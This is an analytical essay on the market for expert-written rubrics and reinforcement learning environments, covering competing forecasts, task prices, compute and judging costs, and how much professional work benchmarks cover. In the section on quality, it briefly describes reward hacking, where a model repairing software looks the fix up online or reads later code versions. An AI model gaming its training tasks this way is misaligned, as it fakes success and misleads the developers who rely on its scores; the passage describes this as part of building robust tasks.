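The sellers disagree about who should do the work. Mercor relies on contractors who average about six hours a week. Erdil and colleagues expected full-time specialists to displace this kind of arrangement, but it has grown. On quality, however, the newsletter writer seanzcai agrees with Mechanize. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai argues that in fields where results are hard to check, experts produce worse data the further they are from their actual jobs, and data firms do better with a small group they treat almost like employees.

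seanzcai also describes a bad incentive. A firm that sells both a test and the data to train for it can make the test artificially harder once models start to pass, so that there always seems to be more to buy. seanzcai sells advice to data firms, and so has a reason to say that they need it, but the incentive is real wherever one company supplies both.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, the conversation in which Patel mentioned the Mechanize price, contains the most direct reply to the sellers. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Laboratories have increased their spending on compute, staff and expert data at the same time, so the improvement in models as data orders grew proves little about the data's effect. Greenblatt guesses that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference, and thinks environments improved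 mainly because researchers learned which ones to build and used AI to help build them. Greenblatt has no data to sell, but expects AI to automate AI research around 2031 and then progress very fast. Such fast progress would be harder if every advance needed more experts.

Greenblatt added that laboratories spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. The comparison shows that a small input can be essential, and it fits the claim that data and compute are complements. But it also undermines Patel's own use of the Mechanize price, because if spending on an input doesn't show how much it matters, a high price isn't evidence that it matters. It would be more useful to know how much the next doubling of expert data adds to a model, but neither of them had a measurement of that.

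Data and compute may also substitute for each other to some extent. Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which is building a shared hub for environments, say in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that reinforcement learning lets a company use compute to get more out of limited expertise. If so, a laboratory that can't find enough cardiologists can partly make up for the shortage by training longer on the rubrics it has, and the price of expert work need not follow the compute budget.

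### Models will soon write the rubrics

The argument for complements shows that good tasks are worth paying for, but not that people have to write them. Many researchers think people soon won't have to.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as passing through stages. Until about 2023, rubrics were mostly a way to evaluate finished answers. They then became a guide for training, and later a reward. In the newest research, a model draws criteria from its own behaviour during training and revises them as it improves. Chen and colleagues expect these criteria to drive open-ended growth in ability.

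The survey's classification of criteria suggests where a model could find them without asking a professional. It can list the requirements in a request, or compare two attempts at the same task and write down what makes one better. It can also turn its errors on earlier tasks into checks, or draw on statutes and financial guidelines. In the West Virginia tax case, for example, a model could presumably find the criterion about the true object of the service in the court's opinion.

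A model that writes new criteria as it improves could also keep finding differences between its attempts, whereas a model trained on a fixed rubric eventually has nothing more to learn from it. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that fixed rubrics approximate complicated reward functions poorly.

Greenblatt further supports this view, saying that models are already good at building environments once they are told what the environment should be like. Researchers who work on automatic methods also have an interest, though a smaller one than the data firms. A university group can't easily hire 182 lawyers and bankers, as Scale AI did, so it has good reason to look for methods that don't need them.

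When an audience member asked about this case, Foody said that a developer trying to improve Anthropic's Fable cannot rely on Fable to write the criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half the criteria right and half wrong, he said, which is too much noise to train on.

Independent errors in a rubric might be tolerable, because they partly cancel if the rubric is long. But when a model writes the rubric for its own answers, the two will probably share errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the patient in the bicarbonate case should receive the full 780 milliequivalents at once. It will recommend that dose in its answers and also write it into the rubric, so training will strengthen the error. A second model from a different developer might catch the error, unless both models learned it from the same textbooks.

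Foody's "half" is an impression, not an experimental result, and he allowed for exceptions. In cybersecurity, one model can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome shows which did better. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. That covers most developers, because only a few laboratories have the strongest models. Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. So even if Foody is right, only the leading laboratories need experts, for the work their own models still fail.

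Experts and models already share the writing. Mercor's experts use chatbots to fill simulated offices with documents, and an AI assistant helps them see where an attempt went wrong. The expert time each rubric takes could therefore fall for years without reaching zero. One reason to expect some human work to remain is that training data made entirely by models often does worse than a mixture that includes some from people, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. Forethought otherwise expects AI to overcome most shortages of data.

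### Buying skills one at a time suggests that models generalize poorly

Millidge and Patel think that if laboratories need professionals in every field, as the sellers claim, this is a discouraging fact about the models. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. His example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits training data that closely resembles the tasks developers use to test models. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth, and who does much better than a child who has just wandered in from the jungle without being any brighter.

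Millidge sees paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and answers as part of the drilling. It reminds him of expert systems, an older kind of AI program that encoded specialists' reasoning as explicit rules. Experts now provide examples for the model to imitate, but somebody still has to collect the expertise skill by skill. He infers that today's models lack the core learning ability that a truly general AI would need. He thinks covering all human skills this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Millidge says he is fairly sure of this from experience, but admits that without detailed evidence it is "theoretically just vibes".

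Laboratories are teaching models in advance to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Building on a quotation from Millidge, Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Patel points out that human workers don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

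Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes the biologist useful. It would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. People learn such things without a training pipeline, and most jobs require them to do so every day.

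He considers two replies. The first is that laboratories need this clumsy training only to create an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. Patel compares this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He adds that a model doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills to do AI research, so the laboratories' purchases suggest they don't expect such a shortcut. The second is that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but says most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

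The spending does not prove as much as the dilemma requires. A lab that expected its models to learn on the job within three years might still buy rubrics now, because customers would pay for the skills in the meantime and competitors would otherwise offer them first. The purchases are good evidence that models don't learn well on the job today, but much weaker evidence about when that will change.

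By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel had accepted the commercial part of this objection, though he still thought each skill took at least hundreds of experts. He estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as many. But a developer can train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions, so training can be extremely inefficient and still profitable. That leaves the question of how much of each job consists of common tasks that developers can train for, which Patel thinks varies by job.

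In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel calls it an open empirical question whether enough training in varied environments would produce a general problem solver. He is doubtful partly because models have been slow to learn to use computers, even though it is easy to check whether, say, an item was ordered. He thinks this is because reinforcement learning also needs a setting that resets, so that the model can try the same thing thousands of times. Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of websites and office software for practice, but nobody can build a copy of an election or a new company.

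Several people have answered Millidge and Patel, disputing different steps of their argument. On a forum copy of Millidge's post, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a commenter offered "the opposite hypothesis". Companies might automate most jobs within a decade or so by repeatedly finding a valuable skill that models lack, building environments for it and including them in the next training run, even if models always learn far less efficiently than people. The commenter also noted that Claude had improved at playing Pokémon without training on it, and that AI was beginning to do parts of the companies' work. The commenter recognized that the weak point is cost, and nobody in the discussion knew what it would take to give every major occupation the attention that mathematics and coding have had.

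Greenblatt disputes the premise that models generalize poorly. He says it is hard to find a field where models did not improve a great deal between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, even among fields where work is difficult to check. He thinks that training in a wide range of environments teaches a model to work out unfamiliar situations, and that a later model could become a good engineer at the chipmaker TSMC without having trained on TSMC's data. But he also says that a model can, in an hour, understand a large code base only about as well as a person does after a few weeks, and not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel's argument concerns the deeper knowledge that comes from such long experience.

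The founders of Mechanize think general ability will come with volume. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they say that meaningful generalization will require tens of thousands of years' worth of task experience. On that view, current purchases are an early step in a process whose main benefit has not yet appeared. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt is sceptical of the idea that bad environments are holding models back and that good ones will soon lead to much faster progress.

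Forethought has the best answer to Patel's joke about volume. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. An automated researcher might therefore generalize poorly and still discover a learning method that generalizes well. But Forethought agrees with Patel that transfer from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited in current models. It says developers may therefore first have to build tasks for most parts of AI research.

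Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing how many expert tasks they need to train a model for each new profession. If the fiftieth profession takes as many as the first, Millidge and Patel are right that little carries over from one profession to the next. If the number keeps falling, models are learning something more general from the rubrics.

Millidge proposed a rougher test that outsiders can run, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute and see where the gains come from. Patel said in August 2026 that he was running such an experiment with Jerry Han, a college student. Greenblatt warned that "data" needs a careful definition. Web text for training has improved mostly because researchers learned to filter it better, so a large gain from newer data could have very little to do with paid experts.

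### Human judgment as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025) would object even to rubrics that were cheap, accurate and available for every profession. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a model can become competent at many things by imitating human writing, but that new theorems and technologies are not in that writing. They also think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

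To go further, a model has to produce its own data by trial and error. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker rewards any valid proof, including one no mathematician would have thought of.

In most other fields, an expert judges whether what the model did was good, or chooses the best of several attempts. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgment, because the expert decides without seeing the consequences. A doctor may approve a model's health advice without knowing whether it made anybody healthier. If the model finds a better strategy that the doctor doesn't appreciate, the strategy earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Silver and Sutton conclude that relying on prejudgment usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on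 the model's performance.

They support this with a thought experiment. An AI system trained on human thoughts and expert answers 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. Experts' approval could not have taken it beyond Newtonian physics, because that required experiments. Unless a model can similarly test ideas against the world, they argue, it becomes an echo chamber for what people already know.

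Silver and Sutton don't mention rubrics, but their argument applies even more strongly to rubrics than to ratings. A person who rates an answer has seen it, whereas someone writing a rubric decides what counts before most of the attempts exist. Suppose that in the bicarbonate case a dose well away from 150 milliequivalents was better for the patient, and one attempt recommended it. That attempt would fail the Essential criterion, and training would probably make the better answer less likely.

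Their alternative is a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the environment. A health assistant might learn from users' heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of strength. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but an expert's grade of the recipe doesn't count. Users would still set the goals. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit what each user wanted, and would adjust as users reported whether they were satisfied.

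Both men have a stake in this approach. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. Sutton is a research scientist at Keen Technologies, according to *Richard S. Sutton*, a profile by Amii, the Alberta research institute he advises. Silver repeated the argument in a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where, Physics World reported, he said that giving a model existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

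The ceiling may be higher than the phrase suggests. People can often recognize good work that they could not have produced, and a rubric can combine the knowledge of several experts. A model could therefore outperform every professional who wrote for it before reaching the limit of what they can recognize as good, though whether any model has done so needs to be tested. Some criteria also come from events rather than from expert opinion, as in the West Virginia case, where a court had already ruled on the tax dispute.

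Forethought responds most directly to the idea of a ceiling. It agrees that developers have mostly improved their data by extracting what experts already know, and that this stops working once models surpass the experts. Developers would then have to construct better data, which is harder. Forethought still expects progress to slow rather than stop, because posing a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It says human experts already build some environments that take models past the human level.

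This reply works well for software and mathematics, where a program can do much of the checking. It is less convincing for a merger strategy or a treatment plan, because checking whether one is better than anything an expert would propose requires knowing what would happen if people followed it.

The practical objection to Silver and Sutton is that the consequences they want models to learn from are slow and scarce. Patel asks how anyone would train a model to win court cases this way, since each verdict may take years and nobody can rerun the trial a thousand times to find out which argument worked. Silver and Sutton partly agree, noting that a new drug will still need trials that take time, and they think such delays may usefully slow AI's self-improvement. Until the verdict or trial result arrives, a rubric substitutes for it, and the rubric's quality depends on how well the expert can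 predict the outcome.

Grounded rewards and rubrics may also belong to different stages of training. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarizes Patel's reply to Sutton that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, and that models trained on human text are a useful intermediate step, as fossil fuels were for industry. In his later essay, Patel extends the idea to the tasks laboratories now buy, arguing that training on them makes a model competent enough for people to give it real work, and that it can then learn from the results.

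Foody's argument has a similar limit. He says people are needed to measure what a model can't do, but that holds only while they can judge the work better than the model can. Mercor would respond by finding a better expert, which would work only until the model could judge as well as the best expert in the field.

### What each view predicts

Of the sources here, only Erdil and colleagues forecast a price, so many entries in this table are inferences from the arguments.

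| View | Price per task | Experts hired | Transfer | Performance against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert work gains value with compute (Foody, Erdil and colleagues) | Rises with the compute spent on each task | Foody expects more in every profession; Erdil and colleagues expect full-time specialists to replace contractors | Improves with many varied tasks, but each profession and company still needs its own | Models catch up on familiar tasks, while experts stay ahead on the hardest and longest ones |
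| Models will write the rubrics (Chen and colleagues) | Falls toward the cost of the compute that writes and checks the rubric | Falls, leaving a smaller number to review and correct | Strong enough for a model to write sound criteria in fields where few experts have contributed | Keeps rising after experts stop writing, if the models' own criteria remain valid |
| Buying skills singly is a sign of poor generalization (Millidge, Patel) | Stays high for each new skill, because little carries over | Hundreds or more for each skill, until models can learn on the job | Weak, especially for long projects and knowledge particular to one company | Good on common tasks, but below experienced staff on the rest of the job |
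| Human judgment sets a ceiling (Silver and Sutton) | Falls in value as models approach the experts' level, and money moves to measuring outcomes | Falls wherever developers can measure real results | Broad only when models learn from the consequences of their actions | Levels off at what experts can recognize as good, and passes it only with grounded rewards |

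## What expert rubrics cost beside compute

Cloud companies publish hourly rates for processors, but nobody publishes prices for expert tasks. The best public figures come from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people for Epoch AI in early 2026, half in calls and half in writing. The respondents worked at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, at the leading laboratories, and at "neolabs", which are newer and smaller developers.

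### What a task sells for

Several interviewees said one task costs $200 to $2,000, which covers the prompt and a means of grading it, such as a rubric or a program. One founder thought $20,000 "would be rare but possible", and that figure comes up only for especially complex software engineering tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

Tasks that require simulated software, unlike a written legal memo, have the extra cost of building a replica. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a replica of a website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, and laboratories reuse replicas for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website would add $100 per task, and a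 $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A seller can copy a finished task for almost nothing and sell it to every laboratory, so a laboratory that wants to keep a task from its rivals has to make up for the lost sales. With so few large customers, a multiple of four or five is roughly what one would expect. Compute has no such markup, because a processor can do only one customer's work at a time. Barber and Denain don't say whether their range of $200 to $2,000 is for exclusive or non-exclusive sales.

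The laboratories try to lower prices. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, probably because competition among vendors makes some kinds of environment cheaper. Investors in those start-ups may also be subsidizing the price. OpenAI spends more on data overall but, they believe, uses fewer vendors, and it is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

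### What the hours cost

Hourly pay gives another rough estimate of the price. Mercor advertises average pay of more than $95 an hour, so a professional who spent four hours on a task and its rubric would earn about $380. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so the laboratory would pay about $570. This is an illustration, not a quoted price, but it falls well within the interview range.

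Under the same assumptions, an hour of expert time costs $142.50. At that rate, $200 pays for less than an hour and a half, $2,000 for 14 hours, and $20,000 for 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. The result doesn't depend much on the share that Mercor passes on. Sacra puts it at 60 to 70%, which would make the price of the four-hour task $543 to $633.

A rubric may take more than four hours. Rubric writers gave The Verge a figure of ten hours, which would bring the price to $1,425. Specialists also cost more than the average. Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor*, relaying a Financial Times article, reports that radiologists earn up to $375 an hour, so four hours of their time would cost the laboratory up to $2,250. Unless models do part of the drafting, the thousandth rubric takes about as many hours as the tenth.

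Doing the work in-house would not change the cost much. A laboratory could save at most the third of the price that Mercor keeps, and it would have to pay its own recruiters, reviewers and managers.

### How many professionals the trade employs

Mercor's accounts suggest that qualified people are still far from scarce enough for prices to rise quickly with demand. Its contractors received about $410 million in the first half of 2026. At $95 an hour, that pays for 4.3 million hours, or about 4,100 people working full time for six months.

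The estimate assumes that contractors were paid only by the hour and that their average rate stayed the same. With the older average of $85, the estimate would be about 4,600 people. The hours also include ratings and other work besides rubrics. Foody's figure of 2.5 million hours in the second quarter doesn't depend on assumptions about pay. It would leave 1.8 million for the first quarter, a plausible split for a company growing so quickly.

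Mercor is only one supplier, so the whole trade is larger. Laboratories spent an estimated $10 billion on training data in 2025. Much of that paid for things other than expert time, but even if all of it had gone to experts at $142.50 an hour, it would have paid for about 70 million hours, the work of about 34,000 full-time professionals. The United States alone has more than a million lawyers and about a million practising physicians.

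The size of Mercor's network is a poor guide to the supply of experts. The company counts more than five million, but only about one in 170 is active in a given week. Many of the rest may have signed up once and found no suitable work.

Supply could still become a problem if the trade kept growing at its recent pace. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in less than three years. If pay and the share of revenue going to contractors stayed the same, Mercor alone would then need about 410,000 full-time workers, or 2.7 million people working six hours a week, which is more than all the lawyers and physicians in the United States. Long before then, the laboratories would have to pay more, accept less qualified people or get more training out of each hour of expert work.

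### Why quality is harder to buy than hours

For now, the trade's main difficulty is quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. Another said the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks of the required quality. Firms that charge for quality control have reason to call it difficult, but a neolab researcher, who is on the buying side, agreed and described motivating contractors and checking their work as "the grunt work".

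Part of checking a task is looking for ways a model could cheat. A model asked to repair software may find the solution online or look at later versions of the code where the bug is already fixed. The interviewees considered resistance to this kind of reward hacking the most important sign of a good task, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". In each iteration, someone has to read the model's attempts, recognize the trick and close the loophole.

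Someone also has to check each task's difficulty. If the model never succeeds, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the task is very hard or impossible. One founder had a second person attempt the task without seeing the answer. In the example above, this blind attempt would add four hours and double the price to $1,140. Even a one-hour review by a second professional would add 25% to the original price. Some rubrics also need a third person's time where a senior reviewer settles disputes, as at Surge AI.

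Some contractors have a chatbot do the work, as the retail specialist interviewed by The Verge did. The neolab researcher asked how a buyer can be sure contractors are "not just using LLMs", and the interviews contain no answer. A chatbot's criterion can look just like a cardiologist's, so a reviewer has to judge whether it is right, which takes almost as much knowledge as writing it. A reviewer who works fast may miss the problem, and a dishonest one may use a chatbot too. The laboratory then pays an expert's rate for a rubric that a model could have written for a few cents.

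Growth makes these problems worse. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), who work at Mercor, say in *When you go from $2 million a month* that the rise in weekly payments from $200,000 to more than $14 million exposed every place where the company's processes and controls had not kept up. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments inside the company and of suspected North Korean workers among its contractors. Mercor says that it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost nothing. A firm that isn't sure who its contractors are can't be sure that they are experts, though such fraud doesn't prove that the rubrics were bad.

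Rubrics still contain mistakes after they are checked. Independent experts did not endorse about one in sixteen of the criteria in *PRBench*. The average rubric there has 17 to 18 criteria, so it probably contains about one that another professional would reject. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, but a wrong criterion with a large weight can misdirect training. According to *Autorubric*, checking whether criteria measure what they are supposed to measure is an open problem.

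Bad simulated software causes similar waste. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that developers have a model write the simulated site and don't check it carefully. If a button doesn't work, the model in training can't learn to use it, however good the rubric is.

Firms can automate some of the checking. Foody says Mercor already spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on its employees' salaries. Foody doesn't say how much of that goes to checking experts' work, but part of what a laboratory pays an expert-data firm evidently already covers compute.

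### What one task costs in compute

Erdil and colleagues argued in August 2025 that the amount of compute a task will use determines whether $570, or even $2,000, is a lot to pay for it. In their example, they started from the price of xAI's Grok 4, which was $15 per million output tokens. They took this price as the true cost of the compute because a developer that uses its processors for training gives up the chance to sell that output.

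They then estimated how long an attempt would be. On SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair, attempts averaged about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that attempts were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens by August 2026. With 64 attempts at each task, the cost of one training run is

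500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

They assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five runs, including experiments, for a total of $2,400 per task. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the total is $480, close to the $500 they considered a sensible price for a task at the time. They forecast a few thousand dollars a task because of the fivefold growth in attempt length.

By late 2026, token prices varied more between models. A million output tokens cost $10 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $20 from Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and $40 from the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, according to Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Laboratories don't publish how long their training attempts are, so most rows of the table still assume 500,000 tokens per attempt. One row extends the fivefold growth to December 2026, which gives about 855,000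 tokens.

| Basis for the price | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | One run of 64 attempts | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, as in the 2025 estimate | 500,000 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 500,000 | $10 | $320 | $1,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500,000 | $20 | $640 | $3,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 500,000 | $40 | $1,280 | $6,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, longer attempts | 855,000 | $40 | $2,190 | $10,900 |
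| Claude Fable 5.2, less a 70% margin | 500,000 | $12 | $384 | $1,920 |

The last row matters because a list price includes profit. R&D World cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% by May 2026. If that margin applies to Fable 5.2, the compute costs less than a third of the list price. The right figure depends on what else the laboratory could do with its processors. If it has more customers than it can serve, using processors for training means giving up sales, so the list price is the right figure. Anthropic may have been in that position in late 2026, since Sacra reports that the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices in the third quarter.

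The number of attempts is less certain than it looks in the calculation. Erdil and colleagues took 64 from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own account gives 16 attempts at each question, which would cut every figure in the last two columns to a quarter. However, people in Barber and Denain's interviews spoke of wanting at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, so 64 may be realistic for hard tasks.

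Pricing every token as output is also a simplification. An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, and AI developers charge a lower rate for these rereads, called cache reads. In *Two Meters* (2026), paddo, a software developer, priced ten days of their own coding sessions with the earlier Claude Fable 5 and found that cache reads made up 67% of the total. Anthropic later cut its cache-read rate from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, which would have roughly halved that bill. Counting only output can therefore understate the cost of a long attempt, but a transcript also includes text that the model reads from files and tools, and pricing that text as output overstates the cost.

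The table implies a cost of $20 to $34 per attempt at list prices. As a rough check, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 on its index of tests. The tests are not training tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Was the forecast too high?

One critic in an online forum agreed with the general argument but thought that Erdil and colleagues had overstated, by at least ten times, what laboratories would spend on the average environment within a year. The critic guessed that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1, not $7.50, because laboratories also train on many smaller tasks and because list prices can be three times what compute costs them. Another participant replied that a 500,000-token attempt isn't especially long, since attempts at hard software tasks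 often use millions.

The critic also expected laboratories to spend about ten times as much on compute for reinforcement learning as on environments, because an industrial process already exists for buying more compute, while nobody can quickly scale up spending on good environments. Barber and Denain's interviews, published some months after the forecast, support this. Most tasks then cost less than $2,000, and prices in the thousands were normal only for exclusive rights, and only if the range reflects shared tasks. If the average task costs a few hundred dollars, the critic was about right.

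The case against cheap tasks still holds despite this criticism. The lowest cost in the table for the strongest model is $1,920 over five runs. Cutting the attempts to 16 would reduce that to $480, which is still more than the cheapest tasks in the interviews cost. A laboratory that saves $200 by buying a worse task risks wasting more than that in training. But this doesn't mean that task and compute should cost about the same. How much to spend on each depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $500 one, and nobody has published that comparison.

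### What judging costs

Training on rubrics also incurs a judging cost, which *Autorubric* gives enough detail to estimate. The experiment used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a published set of instruction-following tasks with expert-checked criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 80% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. The judge, Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $12 for roughly 95,000 verdicts, or about an eightieth of a cent each.

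If the researchers had needed to buy the rubrics, they would have paid about $57,000, nearly 5,000 times the cost of the judging. This assumes one hour of expert time for each of the 402 prompts, at $142.50 an hour. Even if an expert could finish five prompts an hour, the rubrics would have cost close to 1,000 times as much as the judging.

Judging long professional tasks costs more, but probably not enough to matter. Suppose an attempt is a hundred times as long as those answers, which were about 1,000 tokens, and the rubric has 20 criteria. If cost grows in proportion to length, judging costs about $0.25 per attempt, or $16 for a run of 64. When *Autorubric* compared judges on research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. A judge at that price would raise the judging cost to about $90 per run, compared with $1,280 for the attempts at Fable 5.2's list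 price. A laboratory could afford several judges for each verdict, though *Autorubric* found that repeating the same judge improved accuracy only slightly for two of three models and reduced it for the third.

A cheap experiment like the small run also can't prove much about the value of rubrics. The average score on the test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, but the researchers chose that checkpoint using the same test prompts, which makes the gain look larger. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4 mini grade them, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. The training score also peaked in the third of five passes through the prompts and then fell. Judging the extra passes cost almost nothing, but they were no substitute for new rubrics, which the researchers would have had to buy.

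### The laboratories' two budgets

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives the clearest view of a leading laboratory's compute bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that amount for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra reports another $9.863 billion for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion. Much of this pays for answering customers' requests. Neither account reports Anthropic's spending on expert data separately.

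In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year, as Barber and Denain note. Spending $1 billion evenly over the year would come to $750 million in nine months, or 4% of Anthropic's compute expense. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic may not have spent what it discussed, or higher, because environments aren't the only kind of expert data. Greenblatt guesses that laboratories spend ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data, which would put data at 5 to 10% of compute spending.

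Mercor's sales also suggest that expert work costs far less than compute. In the first half of 2026, model developers paid Mercor about $559 million, or 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute. Anthropic was only one of Mercor's large customers, so it paid Mercor less than that, though it also used other suppliers.

An order of 100,000 rubrics for one training run, which is within the range that people in the industry gave The Verge, would also be small compared with compute spending. At $570 per rubric, it would cost $57 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter. Even at $2,000 per rubric, it would be about 2% of that expense.

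Laboratories could therefore afford to pay far more for rubrics. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The increase the next quarter was more than four times the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a whole year. If laboratories still spend so little on data, either they expect an extra rubric to add little to a model, as Greenblatt suspects, or they can't find enough good ones at any reasonable price, as the interviewees say. Both could be true, and a laboratory's total spending isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

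Anthropic's contracts show that compute is much easier to buy in bulk than expert work. According to Sacra, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by November 2026, roughly half of it for the years before 2031 and the rest mostly for 2031 to 2045. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts with experts typically last a quarter or more. A laboratory can order processors years ahead because it knows fairly well what they will do, but it can't order rubrics for a 2030 model until it has seen which tasks that model fails.

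## How much professional work the rubrics cover

The number of rubrics a laboratory needs depends on how much training on one kind of task improves a model at others. If training on contract tasks also makes a model better at insurance appeals, a modest number of rubrics could cover much professional work. If not, the laboratory has to buy rubrics for every kind of task in every profession, and perhaps for each company's way of doing each task.

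### What the public benchmarks reach

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much work AI benchmarks test. It uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks that people in them do, called duties here to distinguish them from training tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to the duties it resembles. A duty counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this measure, 924 duties (about 5%) are covered, and 208 occupations have at least one covered duty. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on duties with little or no coverage.

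The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations and five of the seven legal ones, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They cover lawyers' duties heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all these jobs about equally. In general, the benchmarks are more likely to cover a duty if the occupation's total wages are high.

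Much of the uncovered work is physical, and no written rubric could train a chatbot to do it. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each O*NET duty by reinforcement learning. The models ruled out 43.9% of duties as requiring a body. If the same share of Mercor's list requires a body, about 10,500 duties remain, and the benchmarks cover about 9% of them.

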